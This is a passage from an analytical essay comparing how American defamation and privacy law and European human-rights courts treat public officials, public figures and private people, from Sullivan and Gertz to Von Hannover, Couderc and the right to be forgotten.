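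The justices reasoned that people who argue freely will make mistakes. Critics of the government who had to guarantee every fact would hold back even true criticism, fearing that they couldn't prove it in court or couldn't afford to try. Federal officials already had immunity when they defamed citizens in the course of their duties, and the Court thought citizens deserved similar protection when they criticized officials.

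### Who has to prove it

In Rosenblatt v. Baer (1966), the Court considered which government employees the rule covered. After Frank Baer lost his job running a county ski resort in New Hampshire, a newspaper columnist asked what had happened to all the money in earlier years. The justices said that the rule covers at least those government employees who have, or appear to the public to have, "substantial responsibility for or control over the conduct of governmental affairs". The post must also be one that would attract scrutiny even without the accusation in dispute. A night watchman accused of stealing state secrets therefore remains a private person, even if the accusation interests the public. The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to apply this test to Baer. The test does not consider salary, which usually determines who files a public disclosure report.

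A year later the Court extended the rule to prominent people outside government in Curtis Publishing Co. v. Butts (1967), which combined two cases. In one, the *Saturday Evening Post* had accused Wally Butts, athletic director at the University of Georgia, of conspiring with a rival coach to fix a football game. Butts worked for a private athletic association, so he was not a public official. In the other, the Associated Press had reported that Edwin Walker, a retired general, led a charge against federal marshals during riots over a black student's admission to the University of Mississippi.

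The justices disagreed about the standard, but a majority accepted Chief Justice Earl Warren's view that public figures must prove actual malice too. Warren argued that people without office often influence public decisions as much as officials do. Voters can't remove them, so public opinion may be the only check on them. Walker lost because the news agency had relied on a reporter at the scene of a fast-moving event. Butts kept an award of $460,000. The magazine had no urgent deadline, yet it trusted a man who claimed to have overheard a telephone call through a faulty connection, and its staff didn't check his notes or watch film of the game.

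In Rosenbloom v. Metromedia (1971) the leading opinion went further and applied actual malice to any story of public interest, whoever it concerned. The Court rejected that approach three years later in a case brought by Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer who had represented the family of a young man shot dead by a policeman. According to the Free Speech Center's *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc. (1974)*, the magazine of the John Birch Society, an ultraconservative group, called Gertz a "Communist-fronter" and part of a campaign against the police. The justices held, by five votes to four, that he was a private person and did not have to prove actual malice. He had written books and served on civic bodies, but none of the prospective jurors had heard of him.

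The Supreme Court's *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974) divided public figures into two main groups. General-purpose public figures are so famous or powerful that they must prove actual malice whatever the story is about. Limited-purpose public figures have stepped into a particular public controversy to influence its outcome, and must prove actual malice only for statements connected with that controversy. A famous singer belongs to the first group. A dentist who leads a campaign against fluoride in the water belongs to the second, so he must prove actual malice if he sues over a false story about his campaign, but not over one about his marriage.

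States may let private people win defamation suits by proving only that the publisher was negligent. On matters of public concern, however, these plaintiffs must prove actual malice to get punitive damages, which punish the publisher rather than compensate the victim. Gertz won $400,000 at a second trial in 1981, including $300,000 in punitive damages.

These distinctions can affect millions of dollars in damages. In August 2026 a jury awarded Kai Spears, a former University of Alabama basketball player, $9.25 million because the New York Times had falsely placed him at the scene of a fatal shooting. It was the paper's first libel defeat in more than 60 years, according to *Times v. Sullivan*, a page on Kennedy's blog about the news media. Punitive damages made up $7.5 million of the award, and a private person could win the other $1.75 million by proving only carelessness.

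### Testing the three rationales

Courts give three reasons for requiring public officials and public figures to prove more than private plaintiffs: the public needs to debate those who govern, public figures can use the media to respond, and they chose a position that attracts scrutiny.

*Sullivan* rests mainly on the need for debate. Justice William Brennan wrote that debate on public issues should be "uninhibited, robust, and wide-open", and Warren applied this reasoning in *Butts* to powerful people who held no office. Of the three reasons, this one comes closest to the scaling principle. But taken alone it protects too much speech, because a false story about an obscure person can also be part of an important debate. The justices who decided *Rosenbloom* accepted that consequence, and the majority in *Gertz* rejected it.

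Justice Lewis Powell's opinion in *Gertz* added two other reasons why private people deserve more protection. They have "less effective opportunities for rebuttal" than public figures (Bomboy, 2026, *During final opinions week, the Supreme Court quietly upheld a free press precedent*), and they have not accepted the risk that comes with seeking office or prominence. Powell conceded in a footnote that a reply seldom undoes the damage, because the truth rarely catches up with a lie. He also conceded that some public people may have neither sought attention nor gained a platform, but held that the press may assume they have done both.

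The argument that public officials can use the media to answer false reports applies poorly to patrol officers. They can arrest people and use force, so the public has good reason to discuss how they do their jobs, but television stations are unlikely to invite them to respond. Many American courts nevertheless treat ordinary police officers as public officials. The courts' reasoning makes sense only if power over others can justify the public-official rule even when an official has little access to the media. A junior clerk who stamps forms at a police station has neither that power nor that access, and under *Rosenblatt* she should count as a private person.

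Access to the media isn't enough to make someone a public figure. Mary Alice Firestone held press conferences during her divorce from an heir to a tyre fortune. *Time* magazine wrongly reported that her husband had won the divorce partly because of her adultery. In *Time, Inc. v. Firestone* (1976), the Supreme Court treated her as a private person because a divorce that interests the public isn't a public controversy, and people can end a marriage only through a court.

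The idea that public figures voluntarily accept scrutiny is hardest to apply to people who become famous by accident. In *Gertz* the Supreme Court said that involuntary public figures "must be exceedingly rare". One was Merle Dameron, an air traffic controller who was on duty in 1974 when an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. Years later a magazine blamed controllers for the crash. In 1985 a federal appeals court ruled that Dameron had to prove actual malice, although he had only been doing his job. In *Wells v. Liddy* (1999), another appeals court objected that this made public-figure status depend on bad luck. It required that the person had also acted, or failed to act, in a way that a reasonable person would expect to bring publicity.

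Richard Jewell, a security guard, found a bomb at the 1996 Atlanta Olympics and helped move people away from it. He gave interviews, and days later a newspaper reported that the FBI suspected him. He was innocent. A Georgia appeals court held in 2001 that the interviews had made him a limited-purpose public figure. On this reasoning, a hero who answers reporters' questions has less protection than one who avoids them, though neither has power.

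None of the three reasons explains all of these results. Courts mainly consider whether a person voluntarily entered a controversy, which is easier to prove than power but often a poor measure of it. Whether entering a controversy also morally justifies losing legal protection is a separate question.

### True facts and newsworthiness

If privacy is control over access to information about oneself, *Sullivan* reduces protection for reputation but leaves privacy almost untouched, because a false statement reveals nothing about anyone. The rules on private facts determine whether a newspaper may print true information that someone wants to hide.

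Those rules are usually stated as they appear in section 652D of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law written to guide courts by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under it, a person can sue someone who gives publicity to a matter concerning their private life if the publicity would be highly offensive to a reasonable person and the matter is "not of legitimate concern to the public". Truth is no defence, because the complaint is about the publication of true facts. For the same reason, the actual malice test, which concerns the publisher's state of mind about accuracy, does not apply. Most cases are decided on newsworthiness, that is, whether the public has a legitimate interest in the fact.

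Prominence makes more facts about a person newsworthy because more of them legitimately concern the public. A senator's heart disease, unlike his neighbour's, is a public concern because it may affect whether he can serve. The Restatement still leaves famous people some privacy, so even an actress may keep intimate details such as her sexual relations to herself. Warren and Brandeis drew a similar line in 1890 between facts that bear on a public role and facts that don't.

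But people with no power can also lose privacy when they become newsworthy. The Restatement counts victims of crimes and accidents as involuntary public figures, at least for facts connected with the event. Defamation law nearly always treats the same people as private figures. A woman who survives a train crash can therefore sue over a careless falsehood about her, but she may be unable to stop a true account of her injuries.

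Oliver Sipple, a former marine, grabbed a woman's arm as she shot at President Ford in San Francisco in 1975. Newspapers then reported that he was gay, which his family hadn't known. A California court rejected his privacy claim in 1984, partly because many people in the city already knew. It also found the fact newsworthy, because the story challenged a stereotype of gay men and raised the question of whether prejudice had delayed the president's thanks. Sipple had no more power than any other bystander, but the court allowed the story because it contributed to a debate. In *Gertz*, the Supreme Court had rejected that reason as grounds for exposing private people to careless falsehoods.

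The Constitution limits privacy suits further. In Florida Star v. B.J.F. (1989), a newspaper printed the full name of a rape victim, which it had copied from a police report left in a press room. The Supreme Court overturned the damages she had won. It held that a state may punish the publication of truthful, lawfully obtained information about a matter of public significance only to serve a state interest of the highest order.

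Time, Inc. v. Hill (1967) is probably the main reason that people confuse defamation and privacy law. In 1952, three escaped convicts held James Hill's family hostage in their Pennsylvania home but treated them courteously. *Life* magazine later presented a play about a similar but violent crime as a re-enactment of the family's experience. The Hills sued for invasion of privacy, and the Supreme Court held that they needed to prove actual malice. Because they were objecting to a false story, a wrong that lawyers now call "false light", the case has no bearing on someone who objects to a true one.

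Neither defamation law nor privacy law requires anyone to disclose anything. Officials must list their shares under a separate disclosure law, but a senator or singer can refuse every interview. The press has more freedom to publish what it finds about public figures, but some ways of gathering information remain illegal. In 1973, a federal appeals court ordered Ron Galella, a photographer who had pursued Jacqueline Onassis and her children, to stay at least 25 feet away from her, even though she was among the most famous women in the world.

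The actual malice standard forces the press to disclose some information. A plaintiff has to prove what the publisher believed, so in Herbert v. Lando (1979) the Supreme Court let a former army officer question a television producer about what he was thinking while making a programme.

### The campaign to overturn Sullivan

Justice Clarence Thomas began calling for the Court to reconsider *Sullivan* in *McKee v. Cosby* (2019). Kathrine McKee, an actress, had accused the comedian Bill Cosby of raping her decades earlier, and his lawyer responded with a letter attacking her honesty. Lower courts decided that she had become a limited-purpose public figure by making her accusation publicly. Thomas agreed that the Court should not take her case, which raised only the question of her status, but argued that the actual malice rule had no basis in the Constitution. In *Alan M. Dershowitz v. Cable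 News Network, Inc* (Thomas, 2026), he repeated that the founding generation thought public figures had, if anything, stronger defamation claims than private people.

The justices in *Sullivan* relied on the public's rejection of the Sedition Act of 1798, under which the government prosecuted its critics. This history is good evidence that Americans came to reject criminal punishment for such criticism, but weaker evidence that they also rejected private suits for damages.

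Justice Neil Gorsuch made a more practical case against the actual malice rule in Berisha v. Lawson (2021). Shkëlzen Berisha, the son of a former Albanian prime minister, had sued over a book that linked him to illicit arms dealing. Gorsuch argued that the press of 1964 had editors and fact-checkers, whereas now anyone can publish to millions, and that the rule rewards publishers who don't investigate, since they never find reasons to doubt what they publish. He also thought the rule increasingly left "even ordinary Americans without recourse for grievous defamation".

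The complaint that the actual malice rule protects ignorance is partly right. A publisher who fails to check is safe, as the Times was in 1964, though since 1989 the Court has treated deliberate avoidance of the truth as actual malice. The complaint that the rule burdens ordinary people is stronger, and *McKee* illustrates it better than *Berisha*. The rule depends on the victim's prominence, not the speaker's power, and Cosby was far more famous than the woman his lawyer attacked. Bomboy reports that President Trump's lawyers have also relied on actual malice in defending him against a defamation claim by E. Jean Carroll, a writer who accused him of sexual abuse.

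Defenders of *Sullivan* point to what powerful plaintiffs could do without it. In the Free Speech Center's *Amidst election noise, some good news for the First Amendment* (2026), the media scholar Aimee Edmondson describes Sullivan's suit as part of a pattern of officials using libel law to silence civil rights reporting. She compares it with President Trump's suit against the *Wall Street Journal* over its report on a birthday greeting to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that bore Trump's name. Trump called the letter a fake. Judge Darrin Gayles dismissed the suit on 31 October 2026, reasoning that if a denial were enough to prove actual malice, any public figure could block a story by denying it. Trump has appealed.

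The Supreme Court has so far turned these challenges away. In March 2025 it declined to hear one from the casino owner Steve Wynn, according to Axios' *Supreme Court declines to hear challenge to landmark press freedom case* (2025). Wynn's lawyers had argued that the rule encourages people to "libel first and question never", the Washington Examiner reported.

Alan Dershowitz, a law professor who defended Trump in the 2020 Senate impeachment trial, brought the next challenge. He had sued CNN for $300 million because its commentators told viewers that he thought a president could commit crimes to win re-election without facing impeachment (Whitehurst, 2026). His *Reply Brief* (Dershowitz, 2026) quotes an appeals judge, Barbara Lagoa, who believed that CNN had defamed him and that only *Sullivan* kept him from getting justice. CNN answered that he had no evidence that any commentator seriously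 doubted what they said, and that it had twice invited him on air to explain himself.

On 29 June 2026 the Court declined to hear the case. It takes four justices to hear one, and only Thomas and Gorsuch were in favour. Dershowitz was a poor example of the rule's unfairness, because all three rationales fit him. He had chosen to speak at a president's trial, the public needed to debate what he said there, and the network he was suing had given him airtime to reply.

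Thomas's dissent in that case called for reconsidering the rule for public figures, which would leave room to keep it for officials. In a 1993 book review, before she became a justice, Elena Kagan questioned whether the Court had extended *Sullivan* too far. A narrower category of limited-purpose public figures would help people like McKee and Jewell, who had little power, and would still protect reporters from defamation suits by police commissioners and presidents. It would also be a smaller change than overturning the rule.

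Overturning *Sullivan* might change less than either side expects. Some states, including New York, require proof of actual malice under their own law in many suits over matters of public interest. CNN argued in its *Brief in Opposition* (2026) that state law independently required the same standard in Dershowitz's case.

President Trump asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to revive his defamation suit against CNN, which had described his claims about the 2020 election as the "Big Lie". CNN at first chose not to respond, but on 30 September the Court asked it to, according to the docket of the Supreme Court's *Donald J. Trump, Petitioner v. Cable News Network, Inc* (2026). The request is weak evidence of how the Court will rule, since the justices made the same one in Dershowitz's case before rejecting it. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Fails to Revive Defamation Suit Against CNN Over 'Big Lie'*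 (2025) reports that the appeals court found he hadn't adequately alleged that the statements were false, a problem that would remain even if the Court abandoned the actual malice standard.

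## How European courts weigh a prominent person's privacy

European courts weigh a person's privacy against the value of the particular publication, so a prime minister may be able to object to some pages of a book about him but not to others. The courts consider how prominent the person is, but they do not decide the case by sorting people into public and private figures, as American defamation law does to determine what they must prove.

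### Two rights of equal weight

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty that now binds 46 countries, gives everyone a right to respect for their private and family life, home and correspondence. Article 10 gives everyone freedom of expression. A government may limit either right only if the limit has a basis in law and passes the proportionality test.

People who think their national courts struck the wrong balance can take their country to the European Court of Human Rights. A person who loses a case against a magazine can complain under Article 8 that the state failed to protect her privacy, and a magazine that loses can complain under Article 10. According to the Court's *Guide on Article 10 of the Convention* (2025), the result shouldn't depend on who brings the case, because the two rights "deserve equal respect". The Court also needs strong reasons to overrule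 national judges who have weighed the rights by its criteria, so two countries may lawfully reach different answers on similar facts.

### Criticism of people in office

In 1975 the Austrian journalist Peter Michael Lingens accused Chancellor Bruno Kreisky of shielding former members of the SS and called his behaviour "the basest opportunism". Austrian courts fined Lingens for defamation because he couldn't prove that the description was true. In Lingens v. Austria (1986) the European Court of Human Rights ruled for him. It reasoned that nobody can prove an opinion, and that politicians must tolerate more criticism than private people because they knowingly open their words and actions to scrutiny.

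*Lingens* protects the press less than *Sullivan*, the case it is often compared with. Politicians keep a right to their reputation, which courts must weigh against the interest in open political discussion, and a journalist who carelessly gets facts wrong can lose a defamation case.

The Court still follows this reasoning. McGonagle's *new judgment shows “the spirit of Lingens” lives on* (2026) reports that in Pešić v. Serbia, decided in January 2026, the Court ruled unanimously for an activist whom Serbian courts had ordered to pay damages for criticising a government minister online. The Court also expects lower-ranking officials to tolerate criticism. EMR's *Recent Rulings from the CJEU and the ECtHR Impacting Media Services* (2026) summarises a November 2025 case in which a newspaper had alleged that a forensic doctor at a Spanish court ignored an order to examine a prisoner from ETA,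 the Basque armed group. The doctor lost, because a civil servant carrying out official duties must accept wider criticism than a private person. A month later, however, a former Moldovan judge won her Article 8 case. The head of the country's judicial council had accused her of misconduct when speaking to reporters outside any official proceedings, and the Court thought he had gone too far.

### Princess Caroline and the debate of general interest

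All these cases concerned how people did their jobs. Princess Caroline of Monaco had no official job, but German law classed her as a figure of contemporary society "par excellence", so she had to accept being photographed almost anywhere outside her home. Magazines printed pictures of her in the street, in a restaurant and on a beach.

In Von Hannover v. Germany (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Germany had violated Princess Caroline of Monaco's right to private life by allowing magazines to publish photographs of her daily life. The court asked whether the photographs contributed to a debate of general interest, meaning a debate about a matter of legitimate public concern, such as crime, public health or the conduct of government. It found that they only satisfied curiosity about a woman who exercised no public power.

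The German courts then began to examine each photograph together with its article. They banned two further pictures of the princess but allowed one of her on a winter holiday with her husband, because the article described how the family was coping with the illness of her father, the reigning prince. In 2012 the Strasbourg court accepted this result. The accompanying text made the difference, since the princess had no more power than before.

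*Public interest journalism and privacy in the ECtHR case law* (Koltay, 2026) finds the link to public interest strained, since it is unclear why a daughter's behaviour during her father's illness is a public matter. The 2013 follow-up case supports this objection. The princess lost again, this time over a picture of her and her husband that a magazine printed beside a story about rich people renting out their holiday homes. Koltay concludes that a skilled journalist should be able to connect almost any picture to a matter of public interest.

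### The six criteria

On the same day in 2012, the Court decided Axel Springer v. Germany. The newspaper *Bild* had reported that a television actor, famous for playing a police superintendent, was arrested at the Munich beer festival with cocaine. German courts banned most of the story. The Strasbourg court ruled for the newspaper by twelve votes to five. The arrest was a matter of public record, the police had confirmed it, and the actor had previously sought publicity. As the Human Rights Law Centre's *Freedom of press* notes, people also can't rely on Article 8 to escape the foreseeable results of their own acts, such as committing a crime.

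The judgment set out the criteria that national courts now apply:

- whether the publication contributes to a debate of general interest, which the Court called the "initial and essential criterion", as 5RB's *Axel Springer AG v Germany* records
- how well known the person is, and what the report is about
- how the person has behaved towards the press before
- how the journalist obtained the information, and whether it is true
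- the content, form and consequences of the publication
- how severe the penalty is

The criteria have no fixed weights. Five judges of the European Court of Human Rights dissented in the case because they thought the German courts had already weighed the right factors and the majority had merely repeated the exercise.

### When private life concerns the public

In 2005 *Paris Match* published an interview with a woman who said that Prince Albert of Monaco was the father of her young son, along with photographs of the prince holding the child. A French court ordered the magazine to pay €50,000 and to print a statement about the judgment. In *Couderc and Hachette Filipacchi Associés v. France* (2015) the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that France had violated the magazine's freedom of expression.

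Albert was a hereditary ruler, unmarried and apparently childless. A son born outside marriage couldn't inherit the throne, but his parents might still have married and made him legitimate, so his birth could have affected the succession. The judges also gave weight to the mother's interest in telling her own story. *Grand Chamber challenges male oriented view on keeping silence over mistress* (Voorhoof, 2015) treats her right to do so as a matter of personal identity.

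*Couderc* is also where the Court comes closest to the principle that privacy shrinks as power grows. It said that public figures who hold no official function have, in principle, a wider right to keep their private lives secret than those who do. Koltay objects that the Court doesn't apply this consistently, and it did treat the actor in *Axel Springer* much like a politician.

Even people in high office keep some privacy. In 2004 an Austrian newspaper commented on rumours about the federal president's marriage, and the Austrian courts ruled against it. The Strasbourg court agreed in Standard Verlags v. Austria (No. 2) (2009), dismissing the article as "idle gossip". The rumours were unverified and had no bearing on how the president governed, whereas Albert did have a son, whose birth could affect who would rule Monaco.

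Courts can judge parts of a publication separately. When a former girlfriend of Finland's prime minister wrote a book about their relationship, Finnish courts convicted her only over the passages about their sex life. In 2014 the Strasbourg court found no violation of her freedom of expression.

British courts used the same technique for Naomi Campbell, a model who had publicly denied taking drugs. In 2001 the *Daily Mirror* revealed that she was attending Narcotics Anonymous and printed photographs of her in the street outside a meeting. Her lawyers conceded that the paper could correct her denials by reporting that she was an addict and was getting treatment. In Campbell v. MGN (2004) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled by three votes to two that publishing the details of the treatment and the photographs had violated her privacy. It restored her £3,500 in damages.

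In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the damages Naomi Campbell had won from the Daily Mirror's publisher over photographs of her outside a Narcotics Anonymous meeting, since readers could learn the essential facts without the pictures. But her lawyers' bill exceeded £1 million, and the Court held that making the publisher also pay their "success fees", a bonus for winning, violated its right to freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

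### Relatives of politicians

A politician's relatives hold no office and often did not choose publicity. In 2020 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a Latvian lawyer whom a magazine had secretly photographed as she left a maternity ward with her baby. Her partner chaired a political party, but the pictures added little to any public debate.

In *Charki v. France*, decided in September 2025, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the daughter of a former French interior minister. Investigators had tapped his phone while looking into whether Libya had financed Nicolas Sarkozy's presidential campaign, and *Le Monde* printed transcripts that included his conversations with her about the affair. She sued for €50,000 and lost in the French courts before going to Strasbourg. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Yes to father-daughter wiretapping, the right to report prevails*, the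 Court accepted that the public didn't know her and that publication had harmed her privacy, but it also considered that a judge had authorised the taps, that she had business connections with her father, and that the journalists had left out strictly private details.

In *Mladina d.d. Ljubljana v. Slovenia (no. 2)* (2026), the same page led to different results for a politician and his family. In 2011 the satirical section of the Slovenian magazine *Mladina* printed a photograph of the politician with his wife and young children beside one of the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels with his family. The text mocked the politician's methods of persuasion. Slovenian courts ordered the magazine to apologise and pay him €3,000. The Strasbourg court found that the Slovenian courts had given too little weight to the satire and the public debate behind it. The politician had also exposed his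 family to the press.

The politician, Branko Grims, told Brussels Signal (2026) that the ruling put radical media above children, and that his own children had suffered physical attacks after the publication. But the Slovenian courts had compensated his family in separate cases, and the Strasbourg judgment left that compensation in place. A politician who displays his children may weaken his own privacy claim without forfeiting theirs.

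### Three people's debts

Suppose a clerk at a private bank sends a newspaper a list of overdue loans. The paper confirms the list is accurate and prints an article naming three customers, with a portrait of each. The finance minister owes €400,000. A television quiz presenter owes €90,000. The minister's adult son, a physiotherapist, owes €60,000.

Reporting the minister's debt contributes to a debate of general interest, because her ministry is drafting a tax on banks and the bank she owes could demand repayment at any time. Reporting the presenter's debt would only satisfy curiosity, unless he also advertises consumer loans or gives viewers advice on money. Nobody outside the family needs to know about the son's debt either, unless the bank stopped asking him for repayments when his mother's officials began work on the tax.

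Prominence also counts most heavily against the minister, because she holds office and her debt bears on it. The presenter is famous, but under *Couderc* he has more privacy than she does because he has no official function. The son is unknown to the public, and his position is stronger than that of the daughter in *Charki* because he does no business with his mother and his loan is not evidence in an investigation of her.

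The presenter's own earlier disclosures could weaken his privacy claim. In 2009 the Court ruled for the magazine *Ici Paris*, which had repeated what a singer had already revealed about his wealth and spending in his autobiography. If the presenter has written a memoir about his debts, a newspaper may repeat what he wrote, but it may not treat the memoir as consent to publish his bank records.

All three can complain that the clerk broke the bank's duty of confidence. The Court has held that someone else's illegal act doesn't by itself deprive a publisher of protection. The European Court of Human Rights' *Press country profile* on France lists a 1999 ruling in favour of two journalists whom French courts had convicted after their paper printed tax assessments of the chairman of Peugeot. But a leak can still count against a publisher. In a case reported as *An order requiring the Mediapart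 site to remove transcripts and tapes* (2021), the Court allowed France to order a news site to take down secret recordings made in the home of Liliane Bettencourt, the L'Oréal heiress. The newspaper would therefore be wise to describe the minister's loan in its own words instead of posting the bank's documents.

Under the criterion of form and consequences, the minister's portrait does her little extra harm because the public already knows her face, but the son's portrait lets his patients recognise him. In *SIC* (2026), a Portuguese case, the Court upheld damages and an injunction against a broadcaster that had done too little to limit the exposure of people's images and voices. The newspaper would have lost almost nothing by leaving out the son's picture and name.

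A court would probably let the minister's part of the story stand and order the paper to remove the son's, with modest damages. The presenter would probably win too, though less certainly. Damages large enough to deter the paper from investigating ministers could violate Article 10, even though the son's complaint was justified. The paper's best defence would be *Couderc*, in which the Court judged the article as a whole and accepted that only part of it had to concern a public debate. In the Finnish and British cases, judges assessed the parts separately. Koltay identifies this as an inconsistency in the Court's practice, and the choice of approach could decide whether the presenter wins.

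### Weighing against fixed rules

In the United States none of the three could win a defamation suit, because the story is true. The minister and the presenter would have little hope in a privacy suit, since courts usually let editors decide what is newsworthy. The son would have the best chance. In *Brents v. Morgan* (1927) a Kentucky court ruled for a veterinarian after a garage owner put up a large window notice saying the veterinarian owed him $49.67. But the son would have to overcome *Florida Star*, and the leak wouldn't help him much. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded call about a matter of public concern, because he had taken no part in the recording.

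The main argument for the American approach is that an editor can usually predict the result before publishing. *Mladina* shows the harm that uncertainty can do. A trial court ruled for the magazine in 2013, an appeal court largely reversed the decision in 2014, and Slovenia's Supreme Court and Constitutional Court then sided with the politician. The magazine won in Strasbourg almost fifteen years after it printed the page. A small publisher may reasonably drop a lawful story rather than risk such a long dispute. The European method also lets judges decide which speech is valuable, which Paul Wragg, a media law scholar whom Koltay quotes, calls "paternalistic".

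The argument for the European approach is that courts consider the purpose each piece of information serves. The *Mirror* could correct Campbell's false denials without showing where she went for help, so a court can protect her recovery with little harm to public debate. American labels such as "public figure" are also harder to apply predictably than they appear, as the disagreement over the air traffic controller Merle Dameron showed, and a person's label is a poor guide to whether a particular fact matters.

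Both arguments are strong, but they apply to different stories. Legal uncertainty does the most damage to reporting on how officials use their power, because officials have the means to sue and reporters have the most to reveal. A firm rule is justified in those cases, even if it is occasionally unjust. When the story is about a physiotherapist's debts, a court can weigh the details, since the public loses almost nothing if an editor leaves the debts out. Koltay would go further and drop the public-figure category from privacy cases, so that judges ask only whether the information concerns public affairs.

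The hardest remaining cases involve powerful people who hold no public office. The Court has treated a businessman as a public figure, but not every rich person seeks attention. In April 2026 it allowed civil liberties groups to intervene in Mediarey v. Hungary, a dispute over a journalist's list of the richest Hungarians. TASZ (2026), one of those groups, describes the case as being about the public's access to information. The judges will have to decide whether great wealth is itself a matter of general interest, or only when its owner uses it to influence public affairs.

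## How public status fades

An official's duty to report her finances ends soon after she leaves office, but old reports, news stories and court files about her may last much longer. How much privacy she regains depends mostly on what other people may still do with those records. American courts let people publish most such material indefinitely, while European courts sometimes order a search engine to hide it or a newspaper to remove a name. Most of the leading cases are about people who were briefly famous or had broken the law, so judges have seldom had to decide what a formerly powerful person may hide.

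### Obscure people with famous pasts

An early American ruling partly protected a woman whose notoriety had faded. In 1918 a jury acquitted Gabrielle Darley, a prostitute, of murder. She married, became Mrs Melvin and made friends who knew nothing about the trial. Seven years after the acquittal, the film *The Red Kimono* told her story under her maiden name. In *Melvin v. Reid* (1931), a California appeals court held that film-makers could use the events, because they were in the public record, but not her name.

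William James Sidis lost a similar claim. In 1910, at eleven, he lectured to mathematicians on four-dimensional bodies, and he graduated from Harvard at sixteen. He came to hate his fame, took clerical jobs that needed no mathematics and tried to conceal who he was. In 1937 *The New Yorker* described his untidy rented room in Boston, his odd laugh and his collection of streetcar transfers. In *Sidis v. F-R Pub. Corporation* (1940), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, called the article "a ruthless exposure" but rejected his privacy claim. It reasoned that his later life was still a matter of public concern because it showed whether he had fulfilled his early promise.

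By this reasoning, a famous person can hardly regain privacy by disappearing, since people will want to know what became of him. The judges admitted that the article failed the strict test Warren and Brandeis had proposed, and that Sidis was no politician. He held no power that the public needed to check, and he became famous as a child, so he can hardly have accepted the risk of lifelong scrutiny. The court relied on readers' curiosity, the weakest reason for exposing anyone.

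Defamation raises the separate question of whether a person who was once a public figure must still prove actual malice decades later. Ilya Wolston's aunt and uncle pleaded guilty to spying for the Soviet Union, and in 1958 he failed to appear before a grand jury investigating Soviet espionage. Newspapers in Washington and New York ran 15 stories about him in six weeks, and then he went back to private life. In 1974 a book listed him as a Soviet agent, though nobody had ever indicted him for espionage.

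The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Wolston in 1979 because he had never been a public figure, even in 1958, so it didn't have to decide whether that status expires. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Thurgood Marshall, would have held that it does. He wrote that 16 years had erased whatever public status Wolston once had, because Wolston could no longer get reporters to print his reply and had worked to regain his anonymity. Blackmun added that historians, unlike reporters on a deadline, have time to check their facts. Justice William Brennan disagreed because Soviet espionage was still a legitimate subject of debate.

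Two years later a federal appeals court agreed with Brennan. In 1931 Victoria Price had accused nine black youths of raping her and another woman on a freight train in Alabama. Juries convicted them, but one trial judge, James Horton, threw out a verdict because he didn't believe her. More than forty years later NBC broadcast a drama that portrayed her as a perjurer and told viewers that she was dead. She was alive, now named Victoria Street, and she sued. In *Street v. National Broadcasting Co* (1981), the Sixth Circuit held that someone who becomes a public figure in a controversy remains one when it is discussed later. The actual malice standard gives reporters room to write "the first rough draft of history", and the judges thought historians needed the same room for later drafts, since witnesses forget and sources disappear.

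The court also argued that forgotten public figures can still get the media's attention if they want to comment. Street's experience suggests otherwise, because NBC hadn't known she was alive, and after she complained it broadcast the drama again without the statement that she was dead. The better argument is that nobody can discuss the Scottsboro trials without discussing her testimony, and those trials changed American law on defendants' right to a lawyer and on excluding black people from juries.

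### A hijacker's eleven years

Marvin Briscoe hijacked a truck in Kentucky in 1956. Eleven years later, *Reader's Digest* named him in an article on truck theft without saying when the crime took place. His 11-year-old daughter and his friends learned of it from the article and abandoned him. In *Briscoe v. Reader's Digest Association, Inc.* (1971), the Supreme Court of California let him sue. The court held that the magazine could describe the crime, but that a jury might find no public interest in naming someone who had returned to an ordinary life, unless he had "reattracted the public eye to himself". It called the idea that public matters never become private again "a crass legal fiction". It made an exception for notorious people, such as political assassins, because the public had never forgotten them.

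The same court abandoned most of this in *Gates v. Discovery Communications* (2004). Steve Gates pleaded guilty in 1992 to helping conceal a contract killing. In 2001, after he had served his prison sentence, a television documentary named him and showed his photograph. By then the U.S. Supreme Court had held, in *Cox Broadcasting Corp. v. Cohn* (1975), that states may not punish anyone for publishing true information from court records open to the public. The California judges found nothing in *Cox* that limited this rule to recent records, so Gates lost. His lawyer complained to the *San Francisco Chronicle* about "exposing and re-exposing a guy who's paid his debt to society", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2004).

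Under the resulting American rule, a person keeps public status on the subject that made him public, but not necessarily on new ones. If a newspaper falsely accuses a retired governor of taking a bribe in office thirty years ago, he must still prove actual malice to win a libel suit. If it falsely accuses him of cheating at golf last week, he can argue that he is a private person again, unless he is still so famous that he counts as a public figure for every purpose. Anyone may publish true facts from public court records, however old they are.

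The U.S. Supreme Court has never decided whether time ends public-figure status. The *Gates* court left open what happens when a publisher uses facts that aren't in public records, and it quoted the *Restatement*'s comment that revealing where a former offender lives now "raises quite a different problem". Darley would therefore probably lose today if a film-maker took her name from the trial record, but she might win if he also revealed her married name and address.

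### The right to be forgotten

In Europe, people can sometimes have old information about them erased or made harder to find under the right to be forgotten, which became well known through a Spanish case. In 1998 the newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two notices that Mario Costeja González's property would be auctioned to recover his social security debts. In 2010 a Google search for his name still led to them, although he had settled the matter years earlier. Spain's data protection agency refused to make the newspaper change its pages, because a ministry had ordered the notices to attract bidders, but it ordered Google to remove the links.

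Google challenged the order, and in *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person can require a search engine to stop listing a page in the results for their name, even if the page is lawful and stays online. A name search gathers scattered facts into a profile, so removing a link restores some of the practical obscurity that American judges have protected in government files. According to the text on CYRILLA, a database of internet law, the person's rights normally override the public's interest in finding the page through their name, unless their role in public life gives the public a stronger interest in it. European data protection regulators later advised that politicians, senior officials and business people usually have such a role.

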